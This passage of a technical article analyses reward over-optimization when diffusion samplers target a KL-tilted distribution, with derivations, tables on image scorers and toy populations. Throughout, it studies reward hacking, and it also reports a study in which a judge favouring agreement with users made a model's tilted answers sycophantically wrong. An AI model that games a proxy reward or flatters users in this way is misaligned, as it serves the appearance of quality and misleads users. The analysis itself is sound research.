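# Reward over-optimization when sampling diffusion models from a KL-tilted target

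## Reward models, tilted distributions and over-optimization

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, an open family of such models, turns a text prompt into a picture in a few dozen steps. Its developers pretrained it on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. The resulting base model produces some striking pictures, but many are dull, and a good number miss part of the prompt.

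To get better pictures, people often steer the base model toward a higher reward, which is a numerical estimate of how much people would like an image. A second neural network, called the reward model or scorer, produces this estimate. One way to steer the base model is fine-tuning, which changes its weights so that its images score higher. If fine-tuning goes too far, the score keeps rising while the pictures stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking.

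Another approach keeps the model's weights fixed and samples from the base model's distribution, reweighted so that high-scoring images are more likely. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) built a sampler of this kind in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* and claim that it avoids over-optimization.

### From noise to image

During training, the developers take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

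$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the image is clean. At the last time, $t=T$, almost nothing but noise remains. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and at each step draws

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I)$$

Here $\mu_\theta$, which the sampler computes from the network's noise prediction, is a slightly cleaner version of $x_t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise goes back in. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.)

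Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *GLASS Flows* that most deployed models use samplers that add no fresh noise, because these take less computation. Samplers that do add noise matter more here because they can reach many different images from one half-finished state, and a method that picks among candidates needs candidates that differ.

The noise prediction also gives an early guess at the finished picture. Solve the mixing equation for $x_0$ and put the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of the true noise:

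$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{a_t} \approx \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$$

This is Tweedie's formula. Its right-hand side is the average of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. The average is blurry early in sampling, when those images differ widely, and becomes sharp later, when they are nearly identical.

Almost every steering method relies on the look-ahead reward, which is the score a scorer gives this predicted image. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tracked how early this reward becomes informative by running a 40-step sampler from different random seeds and scoring the predicted image along the way. All the scores were low until about step 15. The better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores separated good final images from bad ones only after about step 30.

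### The scorers

Five scorers recur in the experiments, and four of them are built on CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks that turn images and texts into vectors, so that the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP almost unchanged. The score is the cosine between the image vector and the text vector, with negative values set to zero, times 2.5. It uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. Hessel and colleagues designed the score to judge captions of photographs and did not use human preferences to build it.

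The LAION aesthetic predictor scores only how an image looks. It does not take the prompt as input, so it cannot measure whether the image shows what the user asked for. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, built the predictor by fitting a linear function of CLIP ViT-L/14 image vectors to answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The ratings covered 176,000 pictures made by image generators, 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site and 15,000 logos.

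PickScore and HPSv2 are trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web app where users typed prompts and picked one of two images, then fine-tuned CLIP ViT-H/14 on 583,747 of these examples. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) fine-tuned the same kind of network on 645,090 comparisons by paid annotators, who ranked real photographs and the output of four generators. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP, another vision-language network, because it beat CLIP in their trials. They trained it on most of a set of 136,892 expert comparisons, for prompts written by real users.

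The table gives each scorer's usual values and its accuracy, the share of image pairs it ranks the same way people did. The accuracies come from *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a newer scorer and compares it with the older ones on two datasets, HPD v2 and the broader HPD v3.

| Scorer | Backbone | Usual values | Accuracy, HPD v2 | Accuracy, HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | about 0.75, or 0.3 without the factor 2.5 | – | – |
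| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 to 10 in principle, mostly 4 to 7 | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | about 20, or 0.2 without CLIP's scale factor | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | averages per generator of 23 to 28, or 0.23 to 0.28 without the factor 100 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | averages per generator of −1.24 to 0.54 | 74.0% | 58.6% |

The double values often cause results to be misread. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains that CLIPScore has two because some papers keep the factor of 2.5 and others drop it. Numerically small differences can also be substantial. On HPSv2's animation prompts, the weakest generator in Wu and colleagues' benchmark averaged 23.34 and the strongest 28.24, so a one-point gain is about a fifth of the gap between them. On the aesthetic scale, Schuhmann's counts imply that about half of the 2.37 billion English-captioned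 images in LAION's collection score 4.5 or more, and only about one in 3,800 reaches 6.5.

None of these scorers is close to perfect. On HPD v3, where random guessing would be 50% accurate, the four older preference scorers reach between 58.6% and 65.6%. HPSv3 reaches 76.9%, but its own developers collected that test set. The aesthetic predictor beat ImageReward on HPD v2 without seeing the prompt, which suggests that many of the choices there were based on looks. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In tests reported with the fine-tuning method *DPOK* (2023), ImageReward agreed with human labellers on 74% to 86% of pairs for simple prompts about colour, count, location and composition, and on 65% for complex prompts from users.

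PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP backbone, so a flaw in the CLIP vectors could raise both scores at once. A rise in HPSv2 is therefore weaker confirmation of a gain in PickScore than a rise in ImageReward would be. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1 trained it on images that the aesthetic predictor had scored 5 or higher, roughly the top quarter, so steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward the aesthetic score repeats a selection that already shaped the base model.

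### What over-optimization looks like

Suppose the prompt is "cat and a dog" and the target reward is an aesthetic predictor. The base model mostly returns plain snapshots of both animals, and occasionally a backlit, painterly portrait of the cat alone. The portrait scores higher because the predictor does not penalize the missing dog. Mild steering improves light and composition, which users want. Stronger steering produces more cat portraits and fewer dogs. In the extreme, every random seed returns nearly the same cat portrait, which has a very high aesthetic score but omits the dog the user asked for.

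Reward over-optimization occurs when the target reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Nobody can measure that quality directly at scale, so researchers use human judgements and held-out rewards, which are scores that the method did not steer toward. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues give two symptoms, low diversity and low reward on unseen scorers. Diversity needs a separate check because a hundred copies of one excellent picture would pass any check that scores images one at a time.

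Even without steering, a generator can produce images that look good but are poor in other ways. Wu and colleagues single out CogView2, a 2022 image generator, for combining high aesthetic quality with poor control over content. When Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators, CogView2 came last, with 74 wins against 507 for the first. PickScore has a milder version of this fault. Kirstain and colleagues observed that it often prefers prettier images than plain CLIP does, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

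Earlier measurements of over-optimization come from language models. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized text against the smaller models. As the text moved away from the original language model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. They saw this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the language model's weights.

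### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

Asking only for the highest expected reward invites the glowing cat, so the standard objective adds a price for leaving the base model. Write $p_{pre}$ for the base model's distribution over images and $p$ for the distribution we are free to choose:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{pre})$$

The KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_p[\log (p(x)/p_{pre}(x))]$, measures in nats how far $p$ has moved from the base model. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the price per nat. To find the best $p$, define the tilted target

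$$p_{tar}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{pre}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{pre}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \alpha \log \frac{p_{tar}(x)}{p_{pre}(x)} + \alpha \log Z$$

Put this into $J$. The terms in $\log p_{pre}$ cancel, and what remains is

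$$J(p) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{tar})$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $J$ has exactly one maximizer, $p = p_{tar}$.

For two images $x$ and $y$, the odds of $x$ against $y$ under the target are the base model's odds times $\exp((r(x)-r(y))/\alpha)$. One extra point of reward multiplies an image's odds by 2.7 when $\alpha = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\alpha = 0.1$. A temperature can therefore be interpreted only with the scale of the reward. For example, if HPSv2 scores are not multiplied by 100, $\alpha$ must be 100 times smaller to give the same tilt. Many papers use the tilt strength $\beta = 1/\alpha$ instead, or absorb the temperature into the reward and write $\exp(r(x))$.

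### Two routes to the target

Fine-tuning looks for weights $\theta$ whose distribution $p_\theta$ maximizes $J$ or something close to it. By the last equation, maximizing $J$ is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{tar})$. Reinforcement learning, the approach of *DPOK*, treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. Reward backpropagation differentiates through the scorer, which is itself a neural network. In Xu and colleagues' version, the training program runs the sampler to a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, scores the clean image predicted there, and backpropagates the gradient of that score to the weights. They add the ordinary pretraining loss to limit rapid overfitting. This loss restrains the model, but it is not the KL penalty in $J$. Some fine-tuned models in the literature were therefore not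 trained toward the tilted target, and comparisons with samplers have to account for that.

Changing the sampling means bending each image's path as it forms. Guidance does this with a gradient. At every step it shifts the mean $\mu_\theta$ by $(\sigma_t^2/\alpha)\,\nabla r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$, the direction in which the look-ahead reward increases. An exact method would follow the gradient of the value function,

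$$V_t(x_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\alpha}\right) \,\middle|\, x_t\right]$$

which averages over all the images that could still emerge. Guidance scores the average image instead. If a half-finished state could become a cat on the left or a cat on the right, the average is a ghost of both, and its score says little about either. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this bias as potentially substantial at high noise and trains a network to estimate the value straight from the noisy latent, for newer base models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

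### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, SMC for short, corrects for such errors by running several candidates, or particles, side by side. With $K$ particles and $\hat{r}(x_t) = r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$ for the look-ahead reward, the generic loop is:

1. Propose. From each particle $x_t$, draw a next state $x_{t-1}$ with the base model's random denoising step.
2. Weight. Give each new state the weight $\exp\big((\hat{r}(x_{t-1}) - \hat{r}(x_t))/\alpha\big)$, which is above 1 if the look-ahead reward went up.
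3. Resample. Draw $K$ particles from the current ones with probability proportional to weight, so that strong candidates multiply and weak ones drop out.
4. Repeat until $t=0$, when the predicted image and the actual image are the same.

With four particles, $\alpha = 0.5$ and changes in look-ahead reward of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, the weights are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37. The first particle then fills each of the four places with probability 53%, and the last with probability 7%.

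If the sampler also weights the particles by $\exp(\hat{r}(x_T)/\alpha)$ at the very start, the look-ahead terms cancel along each path, leaving only $\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$, the factor in the tilted target. The proposals can also be guided if the weight includes the ratio of the base model's step probability to the proposal's. A misleading early score can then make the sampler drop the wrong particles, but it doesn't change the target. Kim and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that their sampler's estimates converge to those of $p_{tar}$ as the number of particles grows. Standard SMC often needs thousands of particles, which takes too much compute for image generation. Their algorithm, DAS, needs fewer because it uses guided proposals and phases in the reward gradually.

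KL-penalized fine-tuning and SMC thus have the same target in theory. Kim and colleagues attribute over-optimization to fine-tuning missing that target by concentrating on a few high-reward modes, and they expect a sampler that draws from $p_{tar}$ directly to avoid it. But $p_{tar}$ includes all the scorer's errors. If the image of the cat without the dog scores too high, its factor $\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$ is also too large, and an exact sampler will return the image too often. It is therefore unclear whether sampling from the tilted target avoids reward hacking or removes only the part caused by poor optimization.

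## What exact sampling from the tilted target does to a flawed reward

If the reward has a known maximum $r_{\max}$, we can sample the tilted target exactly by drawing images from the base model and keeping each with probability $\exp((r(x)-r_{\max})/\alpha)$. The kept images follow $p_{tar}$ exactly, because each appears in proportion to its base probability times $\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accept-or-reject rule at every denoising step, with the value function $V_t$ in place of the reward, and proves that the result is exact when the value function is. The paper's upper bound on the number of draws grows exponentially with the reward's range divided by $\alpha$, so the method is impractical for generating images at a small temperature. The sampler is still useful in an argument,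 because any over-optimization it produces must come from the reward and not from the sampling.

Let $u(x)$ be the true quality of an image $x$, for instance the average rating that many people would give it for its prompt. Let $p_\beta$ be the tilted target at tilt strength $\beta = 1/\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ an average under it. At $\beta = 0$, $p_\beta$ is the base model.

### Three properties of the tilt

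Two images with the same reward keep the odds they had under the base model, since the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. For any reward value $s$,

$$p_\beta(x \mid r(x)=s) = \frac{p_{pre}(x)\,e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{x':\,r(x')=s} p_{pre}(x')\,e^{\beta s}} = p_{pre}(x \mid r(x)=s)$$

Now let $\bar u(s) = \mathbb{E}_{pre}[u(x) \mid r(x)=s]$ be the average quality of the base model's images at reward $s$. Then

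$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[u] = \sum_s P_\beta(r=s)\,\bar u(s)$$

Tilting changes only how often each reward level occurs. Whether this improves the images depends on the curve $\bar u$, which a developer could estimate by asking people to rate base-model images from each band of reward scores.

An exact sampler can exploit the reward only through images that the base model can already produce, because an image with zero base probability has zero probability at every $\beta$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) points out that even as $\beta \to \infty$, the target reaches only the highest reward within the base model's support. Sampling that follows gradients of the scorer lacks this protection. In practice, though, a diffusion model adds random noise during sampling, so almost any image has some tiny probability. The protection therefore comes from most exploits being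 rare under the base model, and its strength depends on how rare they are.

To see how quality changes with $\beta$, differentiate the log of the tilted probability. Since $\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z = \mathbb{E}_\beta[r]$,

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log p_\beta(x) = r(x) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[r]$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[u] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[u(x)\,(r(x)-\mathbb{E}_\beta[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(u,r)$$

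Setting $u = r$ gives $\mathrm{Var}_\beta(r)$, which is never negative, so the average target reward cannot fall as the tilt gets stronger. Average true quality falls once its covariance with $r$ turns negative, and from there the sampler over-optimizes. This covariance is taken over the images sampled at strength $\beta$, so a scorer can rank the base model's images well and still rank the tilted sampler's images badly. The divergence from the base model, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p_{pre}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r] - \log Z$, also grows with $\beta$, because its derivative is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(r)$.

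Finally, no distribution at the same KL from the base model has a higher target reward than the tilt. The identity $J(p) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$ from the previous section holds for every $p$. Apply it to some $p$ and to $p_\beta$ itself, and subtract. If both are equally far from the base model, the KL penalties cancel and

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \mathbb{E}_\beta[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

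The last term is zero only when $p = p_\beta$. Wang and colleagues note that information theorists knew this form of solution in the 1960s and 1970s. However, the tilt by $r$ maximizes $r$. The distribution with the highest quality at a given KL is the tilt by $u$, and the tilt by $r$ can have much lower quality at the same KL.

### A population with three types of image

Suppose the base model makes three types of image for the prompt "cat and a dog". Ordinary snapshots are 89% of its output, with reward 5 and quality 5. Good pictures of both animals are 10%, with reward 6 and quality 7. The remaining 1% are exploits, such as the glowing cat portrait without a dog, with reward 7 and quality 3. The tilted target multiplies the three shares by $e^{5\beta}$, $e^{6\beta}$ and $e^{7\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one.

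| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean $r$ | Mean $u$ | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 5.12 | 5.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 5.34 | 5.32 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 5.84 | 5.18 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 6.45 | 4.42 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 93% | 6.93 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The target reward rises with $\beta$ throughout the table. Quality peaks at 5.33 near $\beta = 1.27$, returns to its starting value by $\beta = 2$, and then falls well below it. Relative to ordinary images, tilting makes good images $e^{\beta}$ times as frequent and exploits $e^{2\beta}$ times as frequent, so exploits eventually dominate however rare they were in the base model. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.61 on the base model's images and −0.39 on the images at $\beta = 2$. Exact sampling therefore over-optimizes too, and the accept-or-reject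 sampler would need many base images to do so, about 58 for each one it keeps at $\beta = 3$.

Exact tilting toward a flawed reward can also make a real model less accurate. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted distribution in closed form, without a sampler or training. The reward came from a second copy of the model, prompted to favour agreement with the user. The untilted model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions, and the exact tilt at $\beta = 4$ raised this to 37.7%.

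They then tried to repair the reward by replacing the judge's score with the truth on a sample of labelled answers. With 256 labels drawn from the untilted model, the error stayed above 33%, because 97% of those draws were correct answers, on which the judge's flaw does not show. The same number of labels brought the error down to 2.1% when they were drawn from a distribution that gives extra weight to answers a tilted model might produce. Collecting a label for every answer took about 450 draws from this distribution and more than 14,000 from the untilted model. Accuracy figures for image scorers may mislead in the same way, because people's choices between typical generated images include few of the rare images that a strong tilt returns.

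### The jointly Gaussian case

There is a textbook case in which none of this happens. Let reward and quality be jointly Gaussian over the base model's images, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_u$ and correlation $\rho$. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean and leaves its covariances alone, so the derivative $\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(u,r)$ is the same at every $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[u] = \mathbb{E}_{pre}[u] + \beta\,\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_u, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p_{pre}) = \tfrac12\beta^2\sigma_r^2$$

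If $\rho$ is positive, quality rises linearly with tilt strength, without limit. At a KL of $K$, the gain is $\rho\,\sigma_u\sqrt{2K}$, so a flawed reward only makes the gain smaller. With $\rho = 0.61$, tilting by $r$ achieves 61% of the gain that tilting by $u$ would achieve at the same KL.

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* that, for jointly Gaussian rewards, the KL divergence between the tilt by an approximate reward and the tilt by the true one is half the variance of the error, or $\tfrac12\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{pre}(r-u)$ with the tilt strength written out. Let $J_u$ be the KL-regularized objective with true quality in place of the reward. Steering by $r$ instead of $u$ lowers $J_u$ by $\alpha$ times that divergence, which is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{pre}(r-u)$.

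At $\beta = 5$, the three-type population has a mean quality of 3.26, while a Gaussian population with the same means and covariances would have 5.87. A first check of the scorer would find the same averages and correlations in both populations. They differ in the shape of $\bar u$, which is a straight line for the Gaussian but goes from 5 to 7 to 3 across the three types. Real scores and ratings both have ceilings, so the straight line cannot continue indefinitely, and a large $\beta$ draws images from the top end, where the line is least reliable.

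### Limits on how much quality can fall

The KL penalty does cap the damage. Suppose quality lies in an interval of width $R_u$. The average of $u$ under two distributions can differ by at most $R_u$ times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of images. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[u] - \mathbb{E}_{pre}[u]\big| \le R_u\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{pre})}$$

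This bound holds for any $p$, tilted or not, and for any flaw in the reward. In the three-type example, where $R_u = 4$, it allows a change of 1.01 at $\beta = 1$, while the actual rise is 0.14. At $\beta = 2$ it allows 2.69. Once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, the bound allows a change of $R_u$ or more, so it no longer restricts anything.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the counterpart for unbounded quality. In their model the true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever data it has seen. The core of the proof fits on one line. For any $t > 0$, a standard entropy inequality gives

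$$t\,\mathbb{E}_p[u-\mu] \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{pre}\big[e^{t(u-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac12 t^2\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the base average. Dividing by $t$ and minimizing over $t$ bounds the gain by $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If quality lies within an interval of width $R_u$, Hoeffding's lemma lets us replace $\sigma$ with $R_u/2$, which recovers Pinsker's bound. Applying the argument to $-u$ gives the same bound on the loss, so a small KL rules out both large harm and large improvement.

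The covariance formula gives a cruder limit that doesn't require estimating the KL. If the reward's range is $R_r$, the covariance is at most $R_u R_r/4$ in absolute value, so quality changes by at most $\beta R_u R_r/4$.

The rarity of exploits comes in as follows. For a fraction $q$ of the output to be exploits when the base model makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, the KL must be at least

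$$q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Making half of the output exploits requires a KL divergence from the base distribution of 1.6 nats if exploits are 1% of the base, and 6.2 nats if they are one in a million. The required divergence grows only logarithmically as exploits become rarer in the base.

Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss through the size of the reward's error. Their result applies to any pair of rewards. With the error measured on base-model samples,

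$$J_u(p_u) - J_u(p_r) \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}\; C\;\mathrm{Var}_{pre}(u-r)$$

where $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the tilts by the true and the flawed reward. The factor $C$ is the largest multiple by which a tilt toward $r$, $u$ or any blend of the two raises an image's base probability. Without $C$ this is the exact Gaussian loss. In the three-type example at $\beta = 2$ the variance is only 0.26, but the tilt makes exploits 25 times as common, so $C = 25$ and the bound is 6.4. The actual loss is 1.2. The bound is loose, but it does identify the danger correctly. A low average error on ordinary samples means little when the tilt moves most of the probability to images that were scarce in those samples.

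### Heavy-tailed reward errors

All of these limits assume that quality or reward has a well-behaved upper tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some distribution meets the target within the budget.

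The construction is short. Pick a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all outputs with reward above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative odds. The mean reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of the outputs now scores above $t$. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because in a heavy tail $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$. Take $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ for illustration. With $c = 10$ and $t = 1000$, one output in a hundred scores above 1000, the mean reward is up by about 15, and the KL is 0.15 nats. With $t = 10^6$ the mean rises just as much and the KL is 0.0003 nats. Only one output in 100,000 is then extreme. If true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly moves, so the policy has an enormous reward and is no better than the base model.

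With heavy-tailed rewards, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{pre}[e^{\beta r}]$ is infinite for every $\beta > 0$, so the tilted target does not exist and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. With light-tailed rewards, the trick fails because the KL divergence no longer vanishes as $t$ grows. If the reward is the sum of quality and an independent error, both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality grows without bound as the KL penalty is weakened.

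Image scores do not meet the condition. CLIPScore lies between 0 and 2.5, and PickScore and HPSv2 are cosines multiplied by about 100, so they are also bounded above. Karczewski and colleagues tilt toward an aesthetic score that is linear in a CLIP vector of length one, so its weights set a maximum. ImageReward has no obvious bound, but there are only finitely many images of a fixed size, so it has a maximum too. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about text and add that a bounded reward prevents the failure. For a reward of range $R_r$, applying the Pinsker bound to $r$ itself shows that the target reward can rise by at most $R_r\sqrt{K/2}$, so a negligible KL gives only a negligible gain.

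A ceiling far above the usual scores does little to prevent severe over-optimization, though. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 million of the base model's images has a PickScore of 40, about twice the usual value. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of sampling such an image rather than an ordinary one increase by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so these images make up 83% of the output. The KL is then 14.8 nats. Monitoring the KL would therefore reveal this problem, but it would not reveal over-optimization in the heavy-tailed case.

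Kwa and colleagues also checked reward models for language, and the rewards looked close to normally distributed on text from a chat model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by 0.026. They did not test image scorers. A user of ImageReward could run the sampling part of the test by plotting the scores of tens of thousands of base-model images against a normal distribution.

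Light tails do not explain the over-optimization seen in practice, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. In their example, the reward is right on average at every quality level. Quality is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 for images within one standard deviation of the mean and is zero for all others. Selecting for high reward then picks out middling images whose errors happen to raise their scores. (Their paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but working it out gives 1, the top of the noisy band. Quality stops growing in either case.) The errors in the three-type example also depend on quality, since the scorer underrates good images by one point and overrates exploits by four.

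### Best-of-n and the number of turning points

Best-of-n, like the tilt, depends only on rewards, so it also keeps images of equal reward in their base proportions. It differs in how it weights the reward levels. On the three-type population, best-of-16 returns 15% ordinary images, 70% good ones and 15% exploits, with a KL from the base of 1.48 nats. The table compares it with the tilt at $\beta = 2.4$, which has the same KL.

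| At 1.48 nats | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean $r$ | Mean $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 5.99 | 6.10 |
| Tilted target | 28% | 34% | 38% | 6.10 | 4.93 |

The tilt necessarily has a higher target reward than best-of-16, but its quality is much lower. Best-of-16 can make an image at most 16 times as likely, while this tilt makes exploits 38 times as likely. Best-of-n also fails with enough draws, as its quality is below the base model's beyond 60 draws and is 4.46 at 100. It is not always safer than the tilt, because it depends on the order of the scores and the tilt depends on the gaps between them. If exploits were common and scored only slightly above good images, best-of-n would favour them heavily, but the tilt would raise the probability of both by nearly the same factor.

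Several theoretical papers treat the two methods as near equivalents. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that a variant of best-of-$n$ with a random number of draws comes within about 0.007 nats of the tilt at the same target reward. This result holds when rewards are uniformly distributed, and the three-type rewards are not. Wang and colleagues cite results that best-of-$n$ approaches the tilt in the limit under simplifying assumptions but need not match it at finite $n$.

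Khalaf and colleagues also study how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger, under best-of-n and under exponential families such as the tilt. They replace each reward with its percentile among the base model's outputs and check whether quality rises or falls with this score at the bottom and top of the range. If quality rises at both ends, stronger optimization always helps. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality improves and then declines as optimization gets stronger, which is reward hacking. In the reverse case, quality declines first and recovers later. If it falls at both ends, any optimization hurts, so the base model is best left unchanged. For a softened best-of-n, which picks among the $n$ samples with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, the best setting is where the covariance between quality and reward is zero, just as for the tilt.

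Their claim that quality changes direction at most once, for any bounded measure of quality, is too strong. If we add a fourth type to the example, one image in 100,000 with reward 8 and quality 9, mean quality rises to about 5.3, falls to about 3.9 near $\beta = 4$, and climbs to 8.7 by $\beta = 10$. The proof applies a theorem about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimization. The claim does hold when $\bar u$ rises once and falls once. In general, a peak in measured quality may be only a local maximum, and finding it takes true ratings.

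With such ratings, tuning works reasonably well in their tests. They took 60,000 responses from a small language model and made the proxy reward wrong only on the top 5% of them. With about 50 or more draws, softened best-of-n at its best temperature beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in true reward.

The peak true reward depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then optimized against each small model, both by best-of-n and by exact exponential tilting over 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy under tilting, this fit had $R^2 = 0.991$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.988). Their theory predicts the same growth,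 with the achievable gain limited by the smaller of $\log M$ and the KL budget $K$. If image scorers behaved the same way, HPSv2's peak would be only about 6% higher than ImageReward's, even though its training set is nearly five times as large.

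## Why fine-tuning toward the same target can over-optimize

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same optimum as sampling from the tilted target. A fine-tuned model that reached this optimum would make the same images as the accept-or-reject sampler, with the same share of exploits. Real training stops somewhere else, so the change in quality after fine-tuning has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{pre}[u] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{tar}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{pre}[u]\big)}_{\text{tilt}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{tar}[u]\big)}_{\text{training error}}$$

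An exact sampler has only the tilt term. A fine-tuned model also has a training error, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most $R_u\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{tar})/2}$. Training minimizes this same divergence, and Kim and colleagues base their argument against fine-tuning on the direction of the divergence.

### A divergence that ignores missing modes

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{tar}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log(p_\theta/p_{tar})]$ averages over images that the fine-tuned model makes. An image that the model never makes adds nothing, however common it is in the target. Suppose the target consists of several separate clusters, or modes, and the model reproduces some of them perfectly and drops the rest. If the surviving modes hold a fraction $m$ of the target's probability, then $p_\theta = p_{tar}/m$ on those modes and

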